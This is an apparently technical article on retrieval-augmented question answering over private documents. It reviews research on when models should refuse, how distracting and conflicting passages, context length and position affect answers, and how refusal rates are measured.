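The split varies a lot between models. Of the 115 hand-labeled questions, 63 had sufficient context and 52 did not. The percentages that Joren and colleagues report work out to these numbers of wrong answers.

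| Model | Wrong with sufficient context | Wrong with insufficient context | Total error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9 | 21 | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 8 | 14% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 19 | 18% |

Nearly all of Claude's wrong answers came from questions with insufficient context, so a better search would have helped it most. GPT-4o made half its errors with the evidence in its context, and a better search alone would not have prevented those.

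Even when the model has the evidence, its error rate depends on the task. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored close to 100% on artificial questions that required two linked facts, with contexts of up to a million characters. In the financial test described earlier, GPT-5.4 answered correctly only 40.3% of the time, even with the right document. In the contracts example, an answer of 30 days would also be an error made with sufficient evidence, so a sufficiency check would not detect it.

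### Deciding when to refuse

The simplest safeguard is to refuse whenever a rater finds the context insufficient. Joren and colleagues argue that this would discard too many right answers. On Musique, GPT-4o got about 71 of every 100 questions right, and 34 of those had insufficient context.

Their alternative, selective generation, combines the rater's verdict with the model's confidence in its answer. For Gemini and GPT-4o, a single prompt asks for the two most likely answers and the probability of each. For open models, the researchers sample 20 answers and ask the model five times whether an answer is correct. FLAMe supplies the verdict on the context, scored as 1 for sufficient and 0 for insufficient. A logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several signals into a probability, then combines the two. Written as the chance that the answer is right, it is:

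chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × confidence + c × sufficiency))

The researchers fit a, b and c to questions with known answers. Suppose a is −2, b is 3, c is 1 and the model is 80% confident. The formula then gives an 80% chance that its answer is correct with sufficient context and a 60% chance without. If the tool refuses to answer below a threshold of 70%, it answers in the first case and refuses in the second. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions that the tool answers, but should make the remaining answers more accurate.

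Joren and colleagues report that combining the sufficiency verdict with confidence raised the share of correct answers among those given, compared with a threshold on confidence alone. The gain was 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. It was over 10% for Gemma on HotpotQA when it answered only the questions it was most likely to get right, and over 5% for Gemini when it answered about 70% of them. Gemma showed no gain on Musique because the verdict had a weight of zero in the regression.

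Refusing to answer whenever the context is insufficient looks like a better rule for private files than for public facts. In the hand-labeled cases, it would have prevented 21 wrong answers from Gemini and lost five right ones, none of which the text fully supported. Selective generation needs questions with known answers to set its weights, which a user who has just uploaded twelve contracts doesn't have.

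A check that needs less computation could make the simple rule practical. Chen and colleagues built a scorer called RINSE that adds up three signals: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model treats the passages as sufficient when it reads them together. The scorer takes 36.5 milliseconds per question. Given a sufficient and an insufficient version of the same case, it ranked the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a leading commercial model asked directly and 50% for guessing.

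These scores depend heavily on how researchers create the cases with insufficient evidence. When Chen and colleagues paired passages with unrelated questions, counting shared words picked out the answerable question 99.3% of the time. When the unanswerable questions were about the passage, the figure fell to 57.3%. A rater that does well at rejecting unrelated questions could therefore still accept the price list as an answer to the spending question.

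### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Joren and colleagues also tried to train a small model, Mistral 7B, to refuse. They prepared three versions of a training set of 2,000 questions with retrieved text. The first kept all the original answers. The second replaced a random 20% of the answers with "I don't know". The third also replaced 20%, but only where the context was insufficient.

| Version | Musique: refused | Musique: wrong | HotpotQA: refused | HotpotQA: wrong |
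| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval, no extra training | 11.8% | 59.4% | 9.2% | 44.2% |
| Trained on answers only | 0% | 68.6% | 0% | 56.6% |
| "I don't know" in a random 20% | 1.2% | 75.8% | 0.8% | 57.6% |
| "I don't know" in 20%, context insufficient | 2.2% | 74.8% | 2.0% | 56.8% |

All three versions refused to answer less often than the model did before training. Adding "I don't know" brought back only a few of the refusals that training on answers had removed.

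The design of the training sets probably explains much of this. About 56% of the 2,000 HotpotQA questions, or roughly 1,120, had insufficient context. In the third version, only 400 of those had "I don't know" as the answer, so the other 720 or so trained the model to answer without enough evidence. The researchers also kept whichever saved copy of the model gave the most correct answers, which can favor copies that refuse less. The experiment shows that a small share of refusals in the training data is not enough, but it doesn't show that training can't work.

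Later papers report more success. Zhou and colleagues found that training with passages in the context can reduce false refusals, although the model's confidence did not always match its accuracy even when its refusals improved. *ERA* (2026) separately estimates how far the model's memory and the retrieved text support an answer, then adjusts the training when the two conflict. It reports a better balance between answering and refusing than earlier methods achieved.

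Chen and colleagues object that such training usually rewards a model for answering questions it gets right and refusing those it gets wrong, whatever passages it received, so the model learns the limits of its own memory. They also tested ways of judging evidence on questions about invented news, which a model can't answer from memory. Four methods that relied on a model's answer did barely better than chance, while RINSE, which uses only the question and the passages, ranked the sufficient evidence higher 77.3% of the time. Selective generation may have the same weakness as those four methods, since it relies partly on the model's confidence in its own answer.

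### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain guessing as a result of how developers train and grade models. Some of what a model learns from its training text follows patterns, such as spelling, but other facts, such as birthdays, do not. The researchers prove that a model fitted closely to its training text will make errors even if that text contains none, with a rate of roughly:

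error rate ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes in telling valid statements from false ones

They also show that, for facts without a pattern, the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The terms of a private contract normally appear nowhere in the training text, so a model that isn't given the clause has even less information to answer from.

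Later training could teach the model to refuse instead, but most tests discourage this. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and a refusal score 0, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than a refusal. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Retrieval does not remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better whenever the search fails.

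Their solution is to state a confidence target, t, in the question and penalize wrong answers to match:

penalty for a wrong answer = t ÷ (1 − t)

With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 on average, so it should refuse. If it were 90% sure, it would average 0.6 and should answer.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older o4-mini refused 1% of the questions and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini refused 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A ranking by accuracy puts the older model first, although it made almost three times as many errors. Such rankings give developers an incentive to build models that guess, but OpenAI released the more cautious model anyway, which suggests that the incentive is not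 decisive.

In a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the same researchers tested a safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and refused if its two answers disagreed. The safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The experiment shows how grading can discourage a useful safeguard, but not that grading caused the models to guess.

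That gap is the main weakness of the account. Vempala, one of its authors, described the original work in a talk as "entirely theoretical". *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the original paper names both inability and incentives as causes without separating them by experiment. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives other possible causes, namely that training on human preferences rewards confident replies whether or not they are correct, and that models have no mechanism for estimating what they do not know.

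Kalai and colleagues argue that a model can avoid hallucinating by refusing to answer. They are responding to the view, repeated in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), that hallucination is unavoidable because no model of limited size can be right about everything. A program with a list of stored answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. Hallucination is therefore avoidable in principle, but such a program would be of little use. The practical problem is to refuse without losing answers that the evidence supports.

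The tests of instructions suggest roughly how much each cause matters when a model answers from files. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped filling gaps after one added instruction, so it must have been able to detect them and had filled them by default. Better incentives could change that default. The models that Chen and colleagues tested had a clear instruction to refuse but still answered at least 40% of the questions that lacked evidence. Many of these models probably failed to detect the missing evidence, and a new scoring rule would not fix that unless it also led developers to train models that read more carefully.

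## What irrelevant and conflicting passages do to the answer

Even when a search finds the right clause, it also returns other passages. For the notice question, the model may receive the cleaning contract's termination clause along with 19 other passages, some of which give other suppliers' notice periods. These can make it harder for the model to identify the passage that answers the question.

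### Passages that look like an answer

A distractor is a passage that resembles the question's subject but does not help answer it. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, found a way to measure how badly one misleads a model. They gave the model a question and a single irrelevant passage, and told it to decline if the passage did not contain the answer. The score is the probability that it answers anyway:

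distracting effect = 1 − probability that the model declines

One study called a passage a weak distractor if it scored below 0.2 and a hard one if it scored above 0.8. It then put one distractor next to the passage that contained the answer and counted correct answers.

| Model | Right passage only | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1% | 80.1% | 75.2% |
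| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 73.7% |
| Falcon 3 3B | 78.5% | 74.1% | 67.1% |

A single hard distractor lowered the scores of the seven models tested by 5.9 to 11.5 points, and the largest model's score fell the least. All seven date from 2024, so the scores of current models may fall less.

In one case, the question was which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the right passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor described the popular belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a misconception, but Falcon 3 3B still gave that film as the answer.

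The researchers also had a model write four kinds of distractor. Passages that tentatively suggested a wrong answer were the most misleading on average, and passages that only covered a related topic were the least. In a contract, a sentence such as "the parties may agree a notice period of 30 days" is therefore probably more misleading than a general description of how notices work.

Search worsens the effect of irrelevant passages because the ones it ranked highest were also the most distracting. With a reranker, the irrelevant passages in the top five were even more distracting, since a passage that the reranker wrongly rates as relevant tends to mislead the model too. A reranker still helps overall if it brings in the right passage more often. Changing the model may not help much, because the same passages tended to mislead all the models.

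Amiraz and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on sets of passages full of hard distractors. On one set of questions, its accuracy rose from 12.8% to 32.0% when no passage contained the answer, but only from 56.7% to 59.8% when one did. Most of the improvement therefore came from the model answering from memory when the passages lacked the answer. Someone asking about private contracts would want the model to refuse in that case.

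### More documents, same length

Adding passages also makes the context longer, so an ordinary comparison can't separate the two effects. Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025), in *More Documents, Same Length*, kept the total length constant. They started with 2,417 Musique questions, each with 20 Wikipedia paragraphs, then removed unnecessary paragraphs in stages and lengthened the remaining ones with text from the same articles. The evidence stayed in about the same place.

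The large versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 scored 5% to 10% higher with fewer documents. The smaller versions also improved, but by less, and Qwen2 was unaffected. The number of documents may not explain the whole difference, because the excerpts were longer when there were fewer documents, and the extra text around the evidence may have helped.

For the notice question, these results favor a few long excerpts from the cleaning contract over 20 short ones from all twelve contracts, provided that the search picks the right contract. The liability question needs text from every contract, so its excerpts can't be limited to one.

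When Levy and colleagues replaced the related paragraphs with random ones, the large models instead did better as the number of documents grew. The damage therefore seems to come from documents that resemble the question, rather than from the number of documents.

### Whether random text helps

An earlier study, *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024), reported that adding random documents to the context raised accuracy by up to 35%, while adding related documents without the answer lowered it. This seemed to suggest that developers should pad the context with unrelated text.

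Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, repeated the experiment and got the same result under the original conditions, which were unusual. The models were small and stored their numbers at low precision, the instructions asked for at most five tokens, and the program cut off every answer after 15. When they used newer models with their normal chat format and allowed up to 100 tokens, the benefit shrank for Llama 3 and disappeared for several other models. Many of the original errors were truncated or garbled answers.

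The newer tests still used models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their results don't support adding random text, but the later studies are consistent with the other 2024 finding, that related passages do harm.

### The effect of length alone

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether a longer context worsens a model's answers even when the model can find everything it needs. They put the evidence at the start, the question at the end and filler in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to copy the evidence and the question word for word.

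With about 30,000 tokens of context, Llama 3.1 8B copied both perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%. The researchers then replaced the filler with blank spaces, which contain nothing to distract a model. The table shows the results for three commercial models with 30,000 blank tokens.

| Model | Math problems, no filler | Change | Multiple choice, no filler | Change |
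| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | −7.0 points | 82.4% | −1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 | 95.3% | −6.0 | 82.2% | −67.6 |
| Gemini | 83.2% | +6.2 | 81.9% | −3.9 |

Most of the changes are modest, and Gemini improved at math. Claude's drop of 67.6 points is such an outlier that it may reflect a problem with the format of its answers rather than its reasoning. Length alone can therefore hurt performance, but the effect varies too much between models and tasks to give a general figure.

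In *Context Rot* (2025), Chroma, a company that makes a search database for AI applications, tested 18 models. In one test, the models answered 306 questions about a user's past chats, given either the full history (about 113,000 tokens) or only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model did better with the shorter input. Chroma has a commercial interest in showing that long contexts work badly, although it published its code.

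This comparison combines the effects of length and distractors, since some of the extra messages were on related subjects. It still resembles the choice between giving a model whole files and giving it a few passages. Many of Claude's errors with the full history were false refusals. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chats did not contain the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although they did.

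In another test, Chroma hid one relevant sentence in a long text. As the text got longer, accuracy fell faster when the sentence was less similar to the question.

Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier. Length probably matters less for current models on simple questions, given the near-perfect scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash mentioned earlier.

### Where the evidence appears

Position became the best known of these effects through *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 study by Nelson Liu and colleagues. They found that models made better use of a relevant document at the beginning or end of the context than in the middle. GPT-3.5's score could fall by more than 20 points when the document was in the middle.

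The position of the right document now has a much smaller effect. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave newer models 20 documents and moved the one containing the answer between five positions. The table gives the gap between the best and worst positions.

| Model | English | Spanish | Arabic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 points | 9.8 | 6.7 |
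| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

Most models still did slightly better with the right document at either end. With only 500 questions per position, gaps of about two points could be due to chance. The other 19 documents were chosen at random, which made the right one easier to identify than it would be among real search results.

*Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of both passage position and hard distractors. Qwen 2.5 7B received five passages, one of which contained the answer. With four weak distractors, its accuracy ranged from 79.0% to 82.7%, depending on the position of the right passage. With a hard distractor among the four, it ranged from 71.5% to 76.7%. The hard distractor therefore lowered accuracy more than the worst position did. It also lowered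 accuracy more at the end of the list than in the middle, because distractors have the most influence in the positions where a model makes the best use of evidence.

The position of the question can affect the answer much more than the position of the evidence. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put a math problem either at the end of the context or in the middle of other material. When the other material was unanswered math problems, four recent models scored 16 to 56 points lower with the problem in the middle. With 8,000 tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 100% to 68%. Repeating the problem at the end brought all nine models in the study back to within four points of their normal scores.

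These drops are large, but when a prompt contains other unanswered problems, it may be unclear which one the model should solve. Each score is also based on only 50 problems. The practical lesson is to put the question after the files, as Yeh, Ku and colleagues did in their contest-winning system.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues that the bias toward the beginning and end of the input comes from the models' basic design and is present before training. If so, training would have to overcome it, which would explain why the effect has shrunk but not disappeared. The paper's results come from mathematical analysis and a small model, so they don't show how much of the effect remains in a large one.

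### What happens inside the model

A model processes text in layers, each producing numbers that represent the text so far. In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) compared these numbers for relevant, distracting and random documents in three models with 27 to 109 billion parameters.

In Llama 4, the numbers for random documents separated from the rest by about layer 23. Those for relevant and distracting documents stayed mixed until about layer 35 and never separated completely. So the model seems to detect unrelated text early but has trouble telling a useful passage from one that only looks useful.

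On trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B could not answer on its own, it answered wrongly 1.9% of the time when given one random document and refused the other 98.1% of the time. When given one distracting document, it answered wrongly 25.1% of the time.

In the later layers, the numbers the model computed for a prompt with a relevant document moved back toward those for the question alone. Yeh and Li interpret this as the model giving more weight to what it learned in training. A model wouldn't have learned the terms of a private contract in training, but it may have learned that 30 days is a common payment term, and so could favor an old 30-day clause over a letter that changes it.

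This is only a partial explanation. The researchers observed the numbers but did not test whether changing them would change the answers. They also looked only at the numbers for the last token before the answer.

They conclude that one relevant document is enough to keep a model accurate whatever else is in the context. Their figures support this only for questions the model can already answer. On the other, harder questions, adding three distracting documents to a relevant one lowered accuracy by 8 to 24 points, averaging about 14 across the three models and four sets of questions. Adding three random documents instead lowered it by about 2.5 points. Questions about private files belong with the harder ones, because the model can't answer them from memory.

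### When the files disagree

Distractors are useless passages, but two useful passages can also give different answers. The right response depends on why they differ.

In the payment question, the contract's 30-day term is out of date because the letter changed it to 45 days. A good answer gives 45 days, explains the change, and cites both documents. For the model to do this, the letter's passage or a label has to show that the letter amends the packaging contract.

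Choosing the newest file is a poor way to resolve conflicts between passages. An unsigned draft from last month does not override a signed contract from last year, and neither does a recent invoice with "payment due in 14 days" printed at the bottom. Upload date is even less reliable, since a user may upload the oldest file last.

Suppose the main text of the catering contract caps liability at £500,000, a schedule at the back gives £250,000, and nothing states which one governs. The context is then insufficient to give the cap under Joren and colleagues' definition. A good answer reports both figures and where each comes from, without choosing between them. It may still be able to say whether the catering company has the lowest cap. If another supplier's cap is £100,000, the catering company does not, because both of its figures are higher.

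**Two things with one name.** Suppose the company has a second cleaning contract for another building, with a notice period of 30 days instead of 60. Each period is right for its own building, so the files do not contradict each other. A good answer gives both periods or asks which building the user means. Treating the newer contract as a replacement would be wrong, because both are in force. Labels can also help. *CHOP* (2026), a method for collections of heavily overlapping documents, labels each passage with a category, key nouns and model names.

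Chroma's distractors resemble some of these cases. The question was about the best writing advice the speaker had received from a college classmate. One distractor gave advice from a high school classmate, which resembles the problem of two things with one name. Another gave advice that the speaker used to think was best, "but not anymore", which resembles an old contract term. Adding one distractor reduced accuracy, and adding four reduced it further. The effects were larger in longer texts. With distractors present, Claude models tended to refuse to answer when uncertain, while GPT models gave the most confident wrong answers.

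Chroma's tests with questions about past chats were more encouraging about old versions. Without extended reasoning, the models generally did better on questions about facts that had changed over time than on questions that involved several chats or date calculations. However, a folder of contracts may lack the clear order of a chat history, especially if the tool has cut the date off a passage.

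Models seem to handle conflicting passages better when they reason at length before answering. Li, Li and colleagues examined 65 questions that DeepSeek-V3.2 answered better with reasoning than without. In about 25 of these, the version without reasoning failed to compare or reconcile conflicting information. The sample included only questions where reasoning helped, so it doesn't show how often either version handles a conflict correctly. The documents were also a random mix, and none of the conflicts was designed to test a particular kind of disagreement.

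In all of these tests, only one answer was correct, so we can learn little from them about how often a model recognizes a real dispute and reports both sides. A tool can help by giving the model each file's date and status, such as "signed" or "draft", and telling it to point out disagreements.

### How many passages to include

More passages raise the chance of including the evidence, but they also bring in distractors. For a question with one supporting passage, the trade-off is roughly:

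share correct ≈ chance that the evidence is included × accuracy when it is

Suppose a developer tests three settings and gets these results.

| Passages | Evidence included | Accuracy when it is | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 80% | 80% | 64.0% |
| 10 | 88% | 77% | 67.8% |
| 20 | 91% | 73% | 66.4% |

Going from five passages to ten is worthwhile because the evidence becomes 10% more likely to be included and accuracy falls by only about 4%. Going from ten to 20 is not, because the evidence becomes only about 3% more likely to be included and accuracy falls by about 5%. Additional distractors also make the model less likely to refuse when the evidence is missing, and in that case a refusal is better than a wrong answer.

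Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) found that as they added more passages, the chance of including a relevant one soon leveled off, especially with a reranker, while the share of relevant passages kept falling. They concluded that using more than about ten passages was not worthwhile. With an embedding search, more than 60% of the questions already had at least one hard distractor in the top ten passages.

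In the same study, passages further down the ranking had a distracting effect close to zero, so the most harmful ones were usually in the context already. Adding lower-ranked passages therefore mostly makes the context longer, which current models may tolerate fairly well.

Yeh and Li gave their three models all 20 retrieved documents and compared the results with those for a single relevant document. With all 20, accuracy was the same on average for the easy questions but about nine points lower for the harder ones. In a real tool, the relevant document isn't identified in advance, so the tool can't supply that document alone. The nine points are an estimate of how much a perfect filter would raise accuracy on the harder questions.

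All these results come from questions that usually need only one or a few passages, unlike the liability question. The best number of passages depends on the question, so a tool that uses the same k for every question will give the notice question too many or the liability question too few.

### Removing passages

The obvious way to reduce distractors is a score threshold, but it mostly removes harmless text, because hard distractors score well.

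The distracting-effect score can't solve this problem on its own, because hard distractors and the right passage both make the model answer, so both get high scores. Amiraz and colleagues could tell them apart only because they already knew the correct answers. A tool without those answers has to determine whether the passage answers the question, which is the same problem as judging sufficient context. For contracts, filtering by supplier name is simpler and probably more reliable.

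### Shortening and rewriting passages

Compression keeps the passages but shortens them. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) compared several methods in *Align Documents to Questions*, using four sets of questions and five retrieved passages per question. Their own method, QREAM, uses a small model to rewrite the passages in a form that suits the question.

| Treatment | Correct, Llama 3 8B | Correct, Mistral 7B |
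| --- | --- | --- |
| Original passages | 40.6% | 40.8% |
| LongLLMLingua, which deletes less informative words | 36.3% | 37.7% |
| CompAct, which compresses the text | 40.1% | 39.8% |
| RECOMP, which writes a summary | 40.6% | 40.4% |
| FaviComp, which adapts the text to the model | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| QREAM | 45.6% | 44.9% |

Three of the five methods gave no improvement, and deleting words lowered scores by three or four points. Compression had little room to help in this test because five passages are already short. It might help more with 20 long ones. QREAM added only about 0.02 seconds per question, and it reportedly also helped GPT-5 mini.

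However, rewriting can add facts that are not in the original passages. In the researchers' own check, the passages did not support 9.2% of the facts in QREAM's rewritten text. The rate was 13.8% for a version that used a larger model without the extra training. Some of the unsupported facts may have been true ones from the model's memory, which would raise accuracy on public questions. An added fact about a private contract is more likely to be wrong.

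Repeated rewriting increases the risk of losing details. MergeRAG, the system described earlier, limits the number of rewrites by merging many pairs of passages at once, which reduces 20 passages to ten and then five. Guo, Xu and colleagues point out that merging one pair at a time could rewrite the same text at every step. Reducing 20 passages to five would then take 15 merges, so one passage could be rewritten 15 times. If each rewrite has a 98% chance of keeping a particular detail, such as "unless the parties agree otherwise", the detail has a 96% chance of surviving two rewrites and a 74% chance of surviving 15.

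### Reordering and quoting

Reordering the passages does no harm but helps little. In a 2025 study, Cuconasu and colleagues arranged the top five passages from a search with a reranker in five orders, including a random one.

| Order | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best passage first | 68.5% | 74.3% |
| Best passage last, next to the question | 71.3% | 74.4% |
| Random | 71.0% | 74.6% |
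| Best passages in the model's favored positions | 71.7% | 74.3% |
| Likely distractors in its least favored positions | 70.8% | 75.5% |

None of the arrangements was significantly better than a random order. According to the researchers, this is because relevant passages and hard distractors both rank near the top, so moving one group to a good position usually moves the other there too. For contracts, it may be more useful to keep passages from the same file together and in their original order, so that a definition comes before the clause that uses it.

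Another approach is to have the model quote the relevant evidence first and then answer from the quotations in a new, shorter prompt. Du, Tian and colleagues found that this improved GPT-4o's results by up to 4% on a long-context test. The model can still choose the wrong passages, for example by quoting the 30-day clause but not the letter. But a program can check that each quotation appears word for word in the files, which it can't do with a summary.

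## Measuring refusals

A test of refusals needs both questions that the files answer and questions that they don't. A tool that refused everything would get a perfect score if all the questions were unanswerable, as would a tool that never refused if they were all answerable.

### Four rates and a worked example

Four rates describe how well a tool chooses between answering and refusing:

false refusal rate = answerable questions refused ÷ all answerable questions

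missed refusal rate = unanswerable questions answered ÷ all unanswerable questions

coverage = questions answered ÷ all questions

accuracy when answering = correct answers ÷ questions answered

Suppose a company tests a tool with 100 questions about its contracts, and the files answer 70 of them. Any answer to one of the other 30 counts as wrong, even a lucky guess. At the normal setting, the tool answers 60 of the 70, 54 correctly, and it also answers 12 of the other 30. At a stricter setting, it answers 48 of the 70, 46 correctly, and three of the other 30.

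| | Normal setting | Stricter setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False refusal rate | 10 ÷ 70 = 14% | 22 ÷ 70 = 31% |
| Missed refusal rate | 12 ÷ 30 = 40% | 3 ÷ 30 = 10% |
| Coverage | 72 ÷ 100 = 72% | 51 ÷ 100 = 51% |
| Accuracy when answering | 54 ÷ 72 = 75% | 46 ÷ 51 = 90% |

The normal setting gives 54 correct answers and 18 wrong ones, while the stricter setting gives 46 and 5. The normal setting therefore ranks higher by correct answers but lower by accuracy when answering. Counting correct refusals as successes nearly ties the two settings, at 72 and 73. That total does not show that the stricter setting refuses 12 more questions whose answers are in the files.

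To choose a setting, the company has to decide how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer loses p points, the normal setting scores 54 − 18p and the stricter one 46 − 5p. The scores are equal when p is about 0.62. Someone who opens every cited clause anyway might set p lower, but someone about to send a termination notice would set it far higher and should use the stricter setting.

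Accuracy when answering and the break-even penalty also depend on the mix of questions. If the files contained answers to 90 of the 100 questions and the tool's behavior on each kind of question stayed the same, accuracy when answering would rise from 75% to 86% at the normal setting and from 90% to 94% at the stricter one. The break-even penalty would double to about 1.3. The false and missed refusal rates would not change, so they are better for comparing tests with different shares of unanswerable questions. They still depend on how hard the questions are, and with only 30 unanswerable questions, a single reply changes the missed refusal rate by more than three percentage points.

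Published tests often use other names for these measures. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) mainly reports recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model refuses. Recall equals 100% minus the missed refusal rate. The paper also measures precision, the share of refusals that were right. In the example, the stricter setting has higher recall (90% against 60%) but lower precision (55% against 64%).

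### Missing from the passages or from the files

The rates also depend on whether "answerable" refers to the files or to the passages the model received. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game *Minecraft*. The document collection contained the answer to 700 of the questions, and the search ranked the passage with the answer in the top five for 91% of them. The other 9% are answerable from the files but probably not from the passages.

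In the contracts example, suppose the search missed the answer for six of the ten questions that the normal setting wrongly refused, and found it for all the other answerable ones. Only 64 questions were then answerable from the retrieved passages. Measured against the passages instead of the files, the false refusal rate falls from 14% to 6% (4 ÷ 64), and the missed refusal rate falls from 40% to 33% (12 ÷ 36). The file-based rates describe what the user experiences, while the passage-based rates help a developer find the source of the errors. Here, the search caused six of the wrong refusals and the model caused four.

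The same distinction applies to the wording of a refusal. A tool that has searched only once can report that the answer isn't in the passages it retrieved, but it can't tell whether the rest of the contract contains it. A tool that has read every file in full has a much better basis for saying the contract doesn't contain the answer, provided that it extracted all the text.

Failed keyword searches can help a tool refuse when the documents lack the answer. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) describes a system in which the model specifies which words must appear in the search results. When the researchers removed the supporting passages, this system refused 82.8% of the questions on average, compared with 76.7% for one that combined keyword and embedding search. It also gave fewer wrong answers, 8.3% compared with 12.8%. This is probably because repeated keyword failures are a clear sign of missing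 evidence, whereas an embedding search always returns something related. However, a keyword search for "end the contract" would miss a clause that only uses "terminate".

Thakur and colleagues score false claims that something does not exist separately from refusals. One question asked how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but *Minecraft*'s makers added the item after the cut-off date for the researchers' collection. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and so provided 0 points. Only Gemma's reply counts as a refusal, because Qwen had no basis for saying that the item did not exist.

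A test of tools for uploaded files should apply the same rule. "The contract has no notice period" sounds like a careful refusal, but a user might end the contract immediately because of it.

### How researchers make unanswerable questions

The most direct way to measure refusals is to take an answerable question and delete the evidence. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, did this with 557 questions and an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. They ran each question once with the full index and once after removing all passages from the articles that supported the answer (usually about 30 passages), along with any other passage that contained the answer. The question is worded the same way both times, so its wording doesn't reveal whether the evidence was removed.

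This method is weaker when a model remembers the deleted fact, as it sometimes may. Claude Opus 5.5 answered about 41% of the questions correctly even though no passage supported the answer. Private files largely avoid this problem. A company could delete the termination clause from a copy of the cleaning contract, along with any other text that repeats the notice period, then ask the notice question about both versions.

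Another method uses facts newer than the model's training data. Thakur and colleagues built their collection from *Minecraft* wiki pages as of March 31, 2025, and took 300 unanswerable questions from pages created later. They removed questions with words such as "new" or "recently", which would have revealed the date. Each question also described a situation in the game. All ten models tested without these descriptions refused more of the unanswerable questions. The descriptions presumably help the search find familiar passages that seem relevant, so testing with bare questions may make a tool look more careful than it is with real users.

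A question can also have no answer anywhere. Kirichenko and colleagues collected over 35,000 questions from 20 existing datasets, including ones with false premises, unknown answers or missing details. One question asks how much medicine to give a dog and provides the dose per kilogram, but not the dog's weight. *MuninAI* (2026) distinguishes such questions from those whose answer exists outside the collection. The spending question belongs to the second group, since the company's accounts would answer it. A model that is good at detecting faulty questions could still fail on this one, because nothing is wrong with it.

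Cases in which the documents lack the answer are harder to find than to create. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) started with 491 real questions from company systems in China and assembled 227 such cases. Only 12 occurred naturally, and the researchers created the other 215.

### How to recognize a refusal

A program can recognize a refusal by looking for phrases such as "I don't know". Chandradevan and colleagues used a fixed list of such phrases, and their refusal labels proved reliable when checked with a language model. Phrase matching suits short answers, but a longer reply might contain "the contract does not specify" in a sentence about something else, or begin with a refusal and end with a guess.

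Most of the other studies therefore had a language model judge the replies. People agreed with the judge on 88% of replies in the test by Kirichenko and colleagues and 96% in the one by Thakur and colleagues. In the second test, most disagreements were about replies that acknowledged missing information but then stated that the item didn't exist. An error rate of 12% could account for a small difference between two tools.

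The judges also follow different rules. Kirichenko and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if the model expresses uncertainty, adds caveats or answers only some parts of the question. Miao and colleagues count a reply in which the model states that it can't find the answer, but not one in which it guesses from the context or from memory. A reply such as "The files do not state the notice period, but 30 days is typical" could therefore count as a refusal under the first rule but not under the second.

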